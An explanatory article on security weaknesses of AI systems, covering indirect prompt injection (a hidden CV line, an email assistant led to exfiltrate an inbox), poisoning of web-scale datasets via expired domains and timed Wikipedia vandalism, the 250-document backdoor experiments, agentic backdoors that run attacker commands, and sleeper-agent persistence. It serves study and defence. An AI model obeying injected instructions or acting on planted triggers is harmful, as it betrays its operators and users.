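# Security weaknesses particular to AI systems: training data, model files and natural-language input

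## Why AI systems can be attacked in new ways

AI security deals with attacks on systems that contain a machine learning model. Much of it is ordinary computer security, because models run on ordinary servers next to ordinary code. The rest comes from how people make and use models. A model learns its behaviour from examples, many of them written by strangers on the internet. Developers share finished models as very large files. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, receives instructions as plain text, the same form as the documents it processes. An outsider can interfere at any of these points, often without breaking into a computer. The study of such interference is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for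 the field.

A system's attack surface is every point at which an outsider can influence it or extract something from it. Following a language model from raw text to working product helps identify the model's attack surface.

### How a model is made, stored and put to work

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a fixed procedure for computing with them. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The model then uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the computation again, building a chatbot's entire reply one token at a time.

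Training sets a model's parameters. Few companies describe their training in detail, but the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) does so for six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In pre-training, the largest model processed 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, while the training software repeatedly made small changes to the parameters so that the correct next token became more probable. Mid-training continued this process on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material, including records of models using tools. In post-training, the model attempted tasks such as searching for information, a program scored the results, and the training software adjusted the parameters to favour whatever had scored well. The model was then fine-tuned, which means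 it was trained further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Other developers also have people compare answers, and train on their preferences. The steps from collecting data to the finished model make up the training pipeline.

To keep or share the result, developers write the model from memory to a file (serialisation), which can later be loaded back (deserialisation). The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion parameters and takes up 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter. The team put it on Hugging Face, a model hub, or public site where people share trained models and datasets. A smaller K2-Horizon model takes up 18 gigabytes and suits consumer hardware. Anyone can download such files and upload their own models.

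On its own, a loaded model only continues text. A developer turns it into a product by writing standing instructions (the system prompt) and often by adding a search step that fetches relevant documents and pastes them into the model's input. The developer may also connect tools, so that when the model writes a command, the surrounding program carries it out, for example by sending an email or running code, and feeds the result back to the model. A model that takes actions through tools and reads the results is an agent. Vassilev and colleagues include a reference architecture for companies that adopt language models, a standard layout of a system's parts that shows where threats arise and where controls belong. It has the model at the centre, a software library that coordinates the calls, outside sources such as documents, databases and the web, and outside applications that act on the model's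 output.

### Where the difference from ordinary software lies

When an ordinary program misbehaves, a patient reviewer can find the line of code responsible. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which are learned from examples rather than written by a person, and nobody can tell from reading them how the model will behave. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit these weights the way they often can audit open-source software. In an attack called data poisoning, an outsider can therefore make a model misbehave by adding or altering training data, without changing any code.

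Poisoned training data can degrade a model's performance or make it biased, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that security agencies of eight countries issued jointly in March 2026. A company might notice those effects in testing. Poisoned data can also create a backdoor, which is much harder to notice. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it receives a particular input, called the trigger, so the model seems to work normally to a tester who does not know the trigger. In model poisoning, attackers tamper with a model's parameters directly rather than through its training data, for example by publishing a model that already contains a backdoor.

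Loading a model file can also be dangerous, even if the file is meant to hold only numbers. Python, the programming language used for most AI work, has a general format for saving data, called pickle, that can run code while a program loads a file. The pickle documentation includes the warning "Only unpickle data you trust." If a company downloads a model in this format to evaluate it, loading the file will run any code the uploader put inside before the company can test the model.

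A chat window shows separate messages from a user and an assistant, with the developer's system prompt hidden from view. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that software converts the whole chat into one sequence of tokens, often with special control tokens that mark who is speaking. A model learns in training to respond to these markers, which differ between models, even those descended from the same base model. The markers are only a convention, and no mechanism stops the model from acting on an instruction in the wrong part of the sequence.

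Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It is called indirect when the attacker places the text in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, instead of typing it in as the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may treat the hidden line as an instruction.

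Security specialists tend to recognise this as an old problem. In SQL injection, which is nearly thirty years old, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Vassilev and colleagues describe the flaw in language models as similar. David C agrees but thinks the comparison misleads people about the remedy. A database engine treats commands and stored values differently, so programmers can send the two separately, and a value then never runs as a command, whatever it contains. A language model only predicts the next token and has no separate channel for data. Training a model to prefer its operator's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out, and David C suspects that nothing ever will. His suspicion is a forecast about future research, but the description of current models is not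 seriously disputed. The NIST taxonomy traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to the same missing separation.

### Four kinds of access, four kinds of harm

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they are able to control.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Attacks that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change some of the examples a model learns from | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
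| Model control | Change the parameters, for instance of a model with openly available weights | Model poisoning; stripping out a model's trained refusals |
| Resource control | Change documents, web pages or other material that the model takes in while running | Indirect prompt injection |
| Query access | Send inputs to the model and see what comes back | Direct prompt injection; extraction of system prompts, training data or details of the model |

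None of these kinds of access requires a stolen password. People can get training data control by posting on the public web, and resource control by sending a letter that the system will read. Attackers poison data or parameters before a product exists, perhaps at a different company from the one eventually harmed, whereas the other two kinds of access let them attack a running system without changing its parameters.

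Attacks on AI systems can cause the three kinds of harm traditionally listed in computer security, and a fourth, misuse. An attack on availability keeps legitimate users from getting timely, usable output. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants. An attack on privacy, which older security texts call "confidentiality", extracts information that the system should have withheld, such as a user's documents, the training data or the model's weights. Misuse means getting around the restrictions that an owner has placed on a model, for example to produce harmful instructions. It differs from the other three in that the attacker is often the system's own user, and the people at risk may have no connection with the system.

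The same kind of access can let an attacker cause different kinds of harm. Researchers have used indirect prompt injection, for example, to make a model do a long, pointless task before answering, summarise a source wrongly, and leak private data.

### An email assistant with three ways in

Suppose a company wants an assistant that summarises incoming mail, looks up earlier correspondence and answers routine enquiries. Its engineers download an open model from a hub, fine-tune it on a public collection of customer-service exchanges, and connect it to the staff mailboxes with tools for searching and sending. This is an ordinary setup, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds its argument around a very similar hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot. An outsider with no account at the company can attack this system through the training data, the model file or the mail.

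An outsider can tamper with a model's training data if the data comes from a public collection that accepts contributions. When engineers later fine-tune the model on that collection, it learns whatever pattern the outsider's examples contain. Vassilev and colleagues describe published attacks that make a model give wrong summaries when a query contains a particular word or phrase. If a company used such a model to summarize email, a manager could read misleading summaries of one supplier's emails and accurate summaries of everything else. The outsider never contacts the company and may not know that it exists.

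An outsider can attack through a model file in two ways. They could upload an attractive model to the hub with code that runs when the engineers load it. This code can harm the engineers' machine and anything that machine can reach, even before the assistant produces any output. Alternatively, they could upload a file that contains no code but has altered parameters that create a backdoor. A scanner that looks for malicious code would miss the backdoor, and the engineers' own fine-tuning may not remove it. The NIST taxonomy cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Either attack works only if someone chooses the outsider's model over well-known ones.

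Attacks by email need the least preparation, because anyone who knows an employee's address can put text in front of the assistant. In Meta's scenario, a spam message contains instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker, and the assistant has both the access and the tool to do it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a version that spreads by making the assistant send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list. Unlike with poisoned data, an attacker can send a malicious email today and try different wording tomorrow. If the assistant answers strangers automatically, every sender also has a form of query access, since they can write in and study the replies.

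The company cannot block every attack with a single check. Its mail filter does not scan the training data, and even a careful review of the dataset does not stop an attack that arrives later by email.

### What carries over from ordinary software

The assistant also has all the weaknesses of the software around it. Its engineers install dozens of libraries, any of which may have flaws. NCSC New Zealand reports critical vulnerabilities in several major AI libraries. It also describes a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware too. AI developers are as vulnerable as everyone else to typosquatting, where an attacker publishes a package under a name very similar to a popular one, and to badly run suppliers and unpatched drivers. Model files that carry code are largely a general software weakness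 too, since Pickle is a general Python format and the danger of loading untrusted files is much older than current AI models. The new element is that AI developers habitually download enormous files from strangers and think of them as data.

Ordinary protections also apply to AI systems, but they have limits. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, so the engineers can check that the model they received matches the one the publisher listed. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that shows which key holder vouched for the file and that the file has not changed since. Both catch tampering after publication, but neither shows what happened earlier, as NCSC New Zealand notes of such checks on data. A dataset that was poisoned before it was signed can still have a valid signature.

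Least privilege, giving a component only the access its task requires, may be the most useful principle inherited from conventional security, because it does not depend on spotting the attack. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an early analysis for the security firm NCC Group, advises designers to treat the language model as a potential attacker and give it nothing they would not give an attacker. David C repeats a more exact rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading mail from an unknown sender, the company's assistant could do only what the sender could do, so an injected order to forward the inbox would fail for lack of access. The assistant would also be unable to look up the sender's earlier correspondence, which is a large part of what the company wanted it for.

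## How expired web domains let outsiders alter a training dataset

Before poisoned data can affect a model, someone has to get it into a dataset that a developer will use. For years, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could do this, and studied how much damage altered examples could do or how to detect them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) concluded that an outsider with little money and no inside help could get poisoned data into a dataset, either by buying lapsed web domains or by vandalising Wikipedia shortly before its operators made a copy of it.

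### Datasets that are lists of addresses

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses rather than as image files. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion addresses, each paired with a caption. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, and republishing them would raise copyright and privacy problems, so the curators publish only the list. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever comes back.

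The curators checked the pictures that were at each address when they built the list. Someone who downloads the dataset two years later gets whatever is at those addresses by then. Carlini and colleagues call this weakness split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user can see different things at the same address.

Domain names make this easy to exploit because owners only rent them. When an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what every old address under it returns. The buyer cannot change the captions or add entries to the list. Every later download will collect the buyer's replacement pictures, so the buyer doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when.

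In May and August 2022 the team looked up the domains in ten datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned images. They counted the pictures on expired domains and worked out how many of these an outsider could control by spending $1,000 on domains that were for sale. They also estimated how often people still downloaded each dataset. Five of the ten datasets show the range of results.

| Dataset and release year | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
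|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| CC-3M, 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M, 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en, 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

Older datasets generally had a larger share of their images on expired domains, but new datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released during the study, and on that day an outsider could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains they collected first to expire.

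A much smaller budget would also have worked. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000) would have cost about $60 a year.

Deliberate errors on that scale can affect a model, though random ones hardly would. The team tested this on a private copy of LAION-400M, which they used to train a model that matches pictures with text. For each of ten target pictures they altered 1,000 images, about one in every 400,000, and the model mislabelled six of the ten as intended. In a second test they tried to make a filter for explicit images flag harmless pictures, and succeeded with nine out of ten. So $60 would buy far more images than one target needs, if enough of them have suitable captions.

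To count downloads of the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Their servers answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody outside the team received an altered picture. A notice on each domain explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious buyer could have poisoned.

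The researchers also checked whether someone had already carried out the attack by looking for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In CC-3M they found one, which belonged to a speculator who had replaced every image with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but this does not rule out an attack, because the pictures at about 183 million of its addresses had changed since release and the researchers could inspect only a sample of the domains involved.

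### Snapshots that preserve vandalism

AI developers usually copy Wikipedia from snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a regular schedule, rather than from the live site. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a program that copied articles at random moments would seldom catch any. But if the snapshot program reaches an article after a vandal's edit and before the correction, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently and reaches everyone who trains on it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

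"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" used 18 months of editing records to estimate that an attacker who could predict when articles would be copied could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 were higher than the English figure. Datasets in other languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

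The team made no edits to test this. They acknowledge that their 6.5% figure also leaves out the account blocks and rate limits that would stop anyone from vandalising articles in bulk. The figure is better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot than as the share of the encyclopedia that somebody could corrupt. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other US and allied agencies, repeats the figure without that caveat.

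### What the fixes cost

The standard defence against swapped images is for curators to compute a cryptographic hash of each image when they build the list and publish the hash next to the image's address. The download program then discards any file that doesn't match. Peer reviewers criticised the paper because the attack works only where this ordinary protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. They added that SQL injection also has a complete defence but remains a concern because programmers don't always use it.

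Their reply is convincing, but curators have a good reason to leave hashes out. Websites often resize, crop and re-encode their images, which changes the hash. The team compared the images online in 2023 with an original 2018 copy of CC-3M. Of the 3.3 million images in the dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those still matched. A strict check would therefore discard about 60% of the images that still load, nearly all of them presumably harmless, to exclude a few that might not be.

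COYO-700M instead comes with perceptual hashes, which stay roughly the same as long as the picture looks the same. They still match after an image is resized, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that also matches, so they offer little protection against deliberate tampering.

After the team contacted the curators, six lists gained proper hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also gave img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, an option to check hashes. Checking is still optional, though, and Carlini and colleagues remark that many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Hashes help only if someone checks them. PubFig and another face dataset, FaceScrub, already had hashes before the study, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset used them.

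For Wikipedia, the team proposed two changes to the snapshots. The first was to copy articles in random order over a full day, so that an attacker could not predict when a given article would be copied. Given that editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles, as long as the attacker did not keep restoring the bad edit. The second was to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, which would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

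Both changes harm honest contributors much less than hashes do, because no article is dropped because it changed. A delayed snapshot does omit good edits made during the day-long wait. Neither change helps against subtle falsehoods that editors fail to notice, and small-language editions with few moderators would remain easier targets.

Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before publication, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikimedia adopted either change. Wikimedia's downloads page now directs users to a newer set of exports, so the 6.5% estimate applies to an older system, and its replacement would need a new estimate.

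### How exposed web data is now

Developers still publish image datasets as lists of links. The largest pool in *DataComp* (2023) has 12.8 billion entries, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that every user has to scrape the web again to obtain the pictures. However, DataComp did include a hash for each image from the start, with the label "Safeguard for data poisoning."

Many addresses on these lists soon stop working. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that only 1.12 billion of the 1.39 billion addresses selected from DataComp still worked at the time of download. Most of the missing fifth is probably not open to attack, since a page can disappear while its owner keeps the domain. People also keep downloading from old lists. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a crawl of 941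 million DataComp addresses that was about 40% complete in April 2026.

Some curators now distribute the images themselves instead of relying on links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) comes with archived copies of its images, partly because other people can change what a link leads to, and *MONET* (2026) includes the image files for all of its 103.8 million pairs. Buying an expired domain cannot change such a dataset after its release. But the curators have to store and distribute far more data, and they need images that they may lawfully republish.

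Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies about two billion web pages a month. Developers download the archived copies, so nobody can swap a page afterwards. But no curator checked those pages, so there is no trusted version to compare them against using a hash. *AI Data Security* advises organisations not to use web-crawled data if they lack the resources to vet it.

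An outsider can put text on a page without owning it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections and found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a late-2025 crawl. They then replaced real comments with planted text in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through the steps that developers use to clean web data. About 72% of the planted comments survived conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three shares gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page gets text into training data.

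That is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset. In a 2025 experiment, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to plant that many. They posted nothing on real sites, many of which may block automated comments, so an attacker's chances could be lower than they estimate.

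They also trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred that company in 71.5% of test pairs when 0.1% of its training text was poisoned, against 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning to follow instructions, the gap between the two models shrank from 19 points to under three. This kind of poisoning, at least, seems to fade in later training, although today's commercial models are far larger than any they tested.

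### Poisoned pages outside experiments

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish huge amounts of propaganda. Researchers at DFRLab, part of the US think tank the Atlantic Council, counted about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). They believe the network almost certainly aims to influence language models.

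It is harder to establish whether any model has learned from those pages. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, but its training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed. The model could complete a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. It could not reproduce anything from a site in another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised." The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that some propaganda has reached a model's training data, and that a page's presence in the archive does not reliably predict whether a model will learn it.

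Evidence from chatbots' answers is also mixed. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study of four chatbots the following month, found that only 5% of 416 answers did so. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 8% of answers, almost always when the question concerned an obscure claim that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers blame that lack of coverage rather than deliberate manipulation. But the chatbots could search the web, so the test cannot distinguish what they learned in training from what they looked up.

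The clearest case of deliberately bad data entering a training set comes from opponents of AI. Some website owners run tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Others send crawlers to Poison Fountain, a service that produces plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three such sites between January and June 2026. Most came from one tarpit, Nepenthes, and 14 came from Poison Fountain. The team also searched part of FineWeb, a widely used training dataset, and found one Nepenthes page from 2025 among more than 443 million documents.

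One page of gibberish in 443 million documents will not harm a model, though Zhang and colleagues did not train one to test this. Their results on filtering are more worrying. They found errors in about two thirds of the Poison Fountain code they checked by hand, but 93.6% of the service's code passed a public filter for training data, close to the 95.0% for real code. Searching for known passages would not catch this material either, because the service generates new content for every visitor. A developer who has recorded each document's source, as the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires for public data, could at least remove everything from an address known to serve such material.

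## The 250-document experiment on poisoned training data

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data to change a model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly poisoned 0.1% of the data, or a billion tokens in every trillion. Since developers train larger models on more text, this assumption implied that larger models were harder to poison.

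Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that 250 documents could create a backdoor in models of every size they trained. The team came mainly from Anthropic (the maker of Claude), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI.

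### How the experiment worked

The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model out of a given amount of computing, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training data, the team also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

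The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests shows up only after the model has been trained to refuse them.

For each of 300 test passages, the researchers compared the model's output with and without the trigger. They measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of a text's n tokens, each given the tokens before it, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were on average as improbable as a random pick from 50 equally likely options. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text had visibly degraded.

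The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, with a final rise in perplexity of more than 200. With 250 documents, the effect was weakest in the 600-million-parameter model, even though poisoned documents made up the largest share of its training data. The backdoors also appeared after models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text they had seen in between.

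### Why a fixed count is so different from a fixed share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. They make up a smaller share of the training set as it grows. If an attacker instead had to poison a fixed share, such as 0.1%, the number of documents needed would grow with the training set.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
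|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The gap is much wider for current models. An attacker would need about nine million documents of this length to make up 0.1% of the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pre-train the largest K2-Horizon model, whereas 250 documents would contribute one token in every 36 million.

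Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models offset the dilution by learning from fewer examples. That cannot be the whole explanation, because doubling the clean text for a model of the same size also made little difference. Clean text presumably has little effect because it hardly ever contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no evidence about what should follow the trigger.

The team found the same pattern when they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same training step.

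In fine-tuning, the researchers taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, which again made little difference. They fitted a curve in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds between three and four poisoned examples. They warn that other curves would fit about as well. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, and the language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried.

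Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a particular name appeared. The examples had no effect on their own. When the team added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not produce this result.

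Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every example contains both the task and the trigger, nothing in the data shows which of the two goes with German. Clean examples of the task without the trigger show that it is the trigger. The model still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and adding unrelated clean data weakened the backdoor. Even so, developers who vet a dataset by training on it separately might find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the dataset with good data.

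The poisoned share of the training data still matters when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted larger fractions of the training text and measured the damage on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. A smaller share therefore does less general damage to a given model, and a few hundred bad documents among billions would do almost none.

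### From gibberish to harmful actions

A model that writes gibberish when triggered is a nuisance, but it does not leak data or damage a computer. In its account of the study, Anthropic calls the behaviour low-stakes and says earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or get around safeguards. The Llama experiment produced a harmful behaviour from few examples, but an attacker would need access to fine-tuning data, which developers usually check more carefully than web pages.

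*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a dangerous behaviour planted in pre-training. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2025 study. The team trained models on 100 billion tokens and turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. The team counted a test prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, reasoning that a real attacker would get many chances. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the attack on the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request. The figure was 10.5% when the attacker had to get an unusual trigger in front of the agent.

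This attack needed far more than 250 documents. In one run with the unusual trigger, the success rate fell from 20.0% at the full 0.1% poisoning rate, or roughly 500,000 documents, to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. An agent that handles thousands of tasks a day might still run the command occasionally. But ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study had only a faint effect, so the claim that 250 can plant a harmful action remains unproven. Hu and colleagues also trained all their models on the same amount of text, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

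Neither team has tested a model near the size of the leading ones. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 29 times as many parameters as the largest model in the 2025 study and was trained on 58 times as much text. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold.

The available evidence gives little reason to expect size to protect a model from backdoors. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the natural trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar trend in fine-tuning, where a model with 7 billion parameters reliably acquired a backdoor from 15 poisoned examples, while one with 1.5 billion needed at least 23.

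### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, may not remove a backdoor planted earlier. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a Claude model to misbehave on cue, for instance by writing insecure code, and then gave it standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

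Zhang and colleagues pointed out that this set-up gave the attacker a lot of access after pre-training, which someone who only posts text on the web would not have. In their own experiments, they poisoned only the pre-training data, then fine-tuned the models on good answers and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A backdoor that made the model output gibberish survived both steps even when only 0.001% of the pre-training data was poisoned, but one meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not.

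Souly and colleagues found that further training mostly weakened their backdoors. More pre-training on clean text slowly eroded the language-switching backdoor, and enough clean fine-tuning brought the Llama backdoor's success close to zero. As a stand-in for safety training, they also taught the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, which almost eliminated its backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples weakened the backdoor considerably. This was an easy test because the training corrected exactly the behaviour that the backdoor produced, whereas a real developer would not know what to correct.

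Results from 2026 also differ on whether later training disables a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted through poisoned refusal examples during fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, by contrast, the backdoor remained active. Its success rate with the natural trigger was low straight after pre-training, because the model had not yet been trained on the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the rate rose to 92.0%. It was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised tasks and software rewarded correct results.

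One explanation would fit most of these results. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it may also wear away a backdoor that interferes with refusals. It doesn't address gibberish or a particular command that follows a trigger absent from its data, so those associations may stay intact. The planted brand preference that Graf and colleagues studied had no trigger and affected ordinary answers. It faded more in larger models. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in the model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in those with 709 million or more. This explanation rests on a handful of experiments with different models and methods, and the leading developers' training involves steps that none of them included. For example, Hu and colleagues say nobody knows how mid-training on higher-quality data would affect their backdoor.

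### What filtering can do

If later training cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor, keeping poison out of the data matters more. Standard filters are not designed to recognise it. The filters passed only 5.5% of Graf and colleagues' planted comments, but they also passed only 7.2% of genuine ones, because they were mostly discarding poor pages regardless of who had written the comments.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. Rewriting all training data might therefore stop the attack in the 2025 study, but an attack written in natural prose would be more likely to succeed.

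A fixed count also makes an imperfect filter less useful. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the training set must plant 25,000, which is a lot of work but still a tiny part of the web. If the attacker needed 0.1% of a dataset as large as K2-Horizon's, the same filter would raise the number from nine million to about 900 million. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly every poisoned document. In their experiments, the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document was also harder to filter.

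Anthropic considers data poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. That advantage depends on the developer having methods that can find a backdoor.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually cannot inspect the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. Ordinary capability tests do not help it detect poisoning. After pre-training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

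Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that can be used without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. It looks for three signs: a backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, it often reproduces fragments of the data that created the backdoor, and many backdoors respond to approximate versions of their trigger. Because of the third sign, the scanner does not have to find the exact trigger.

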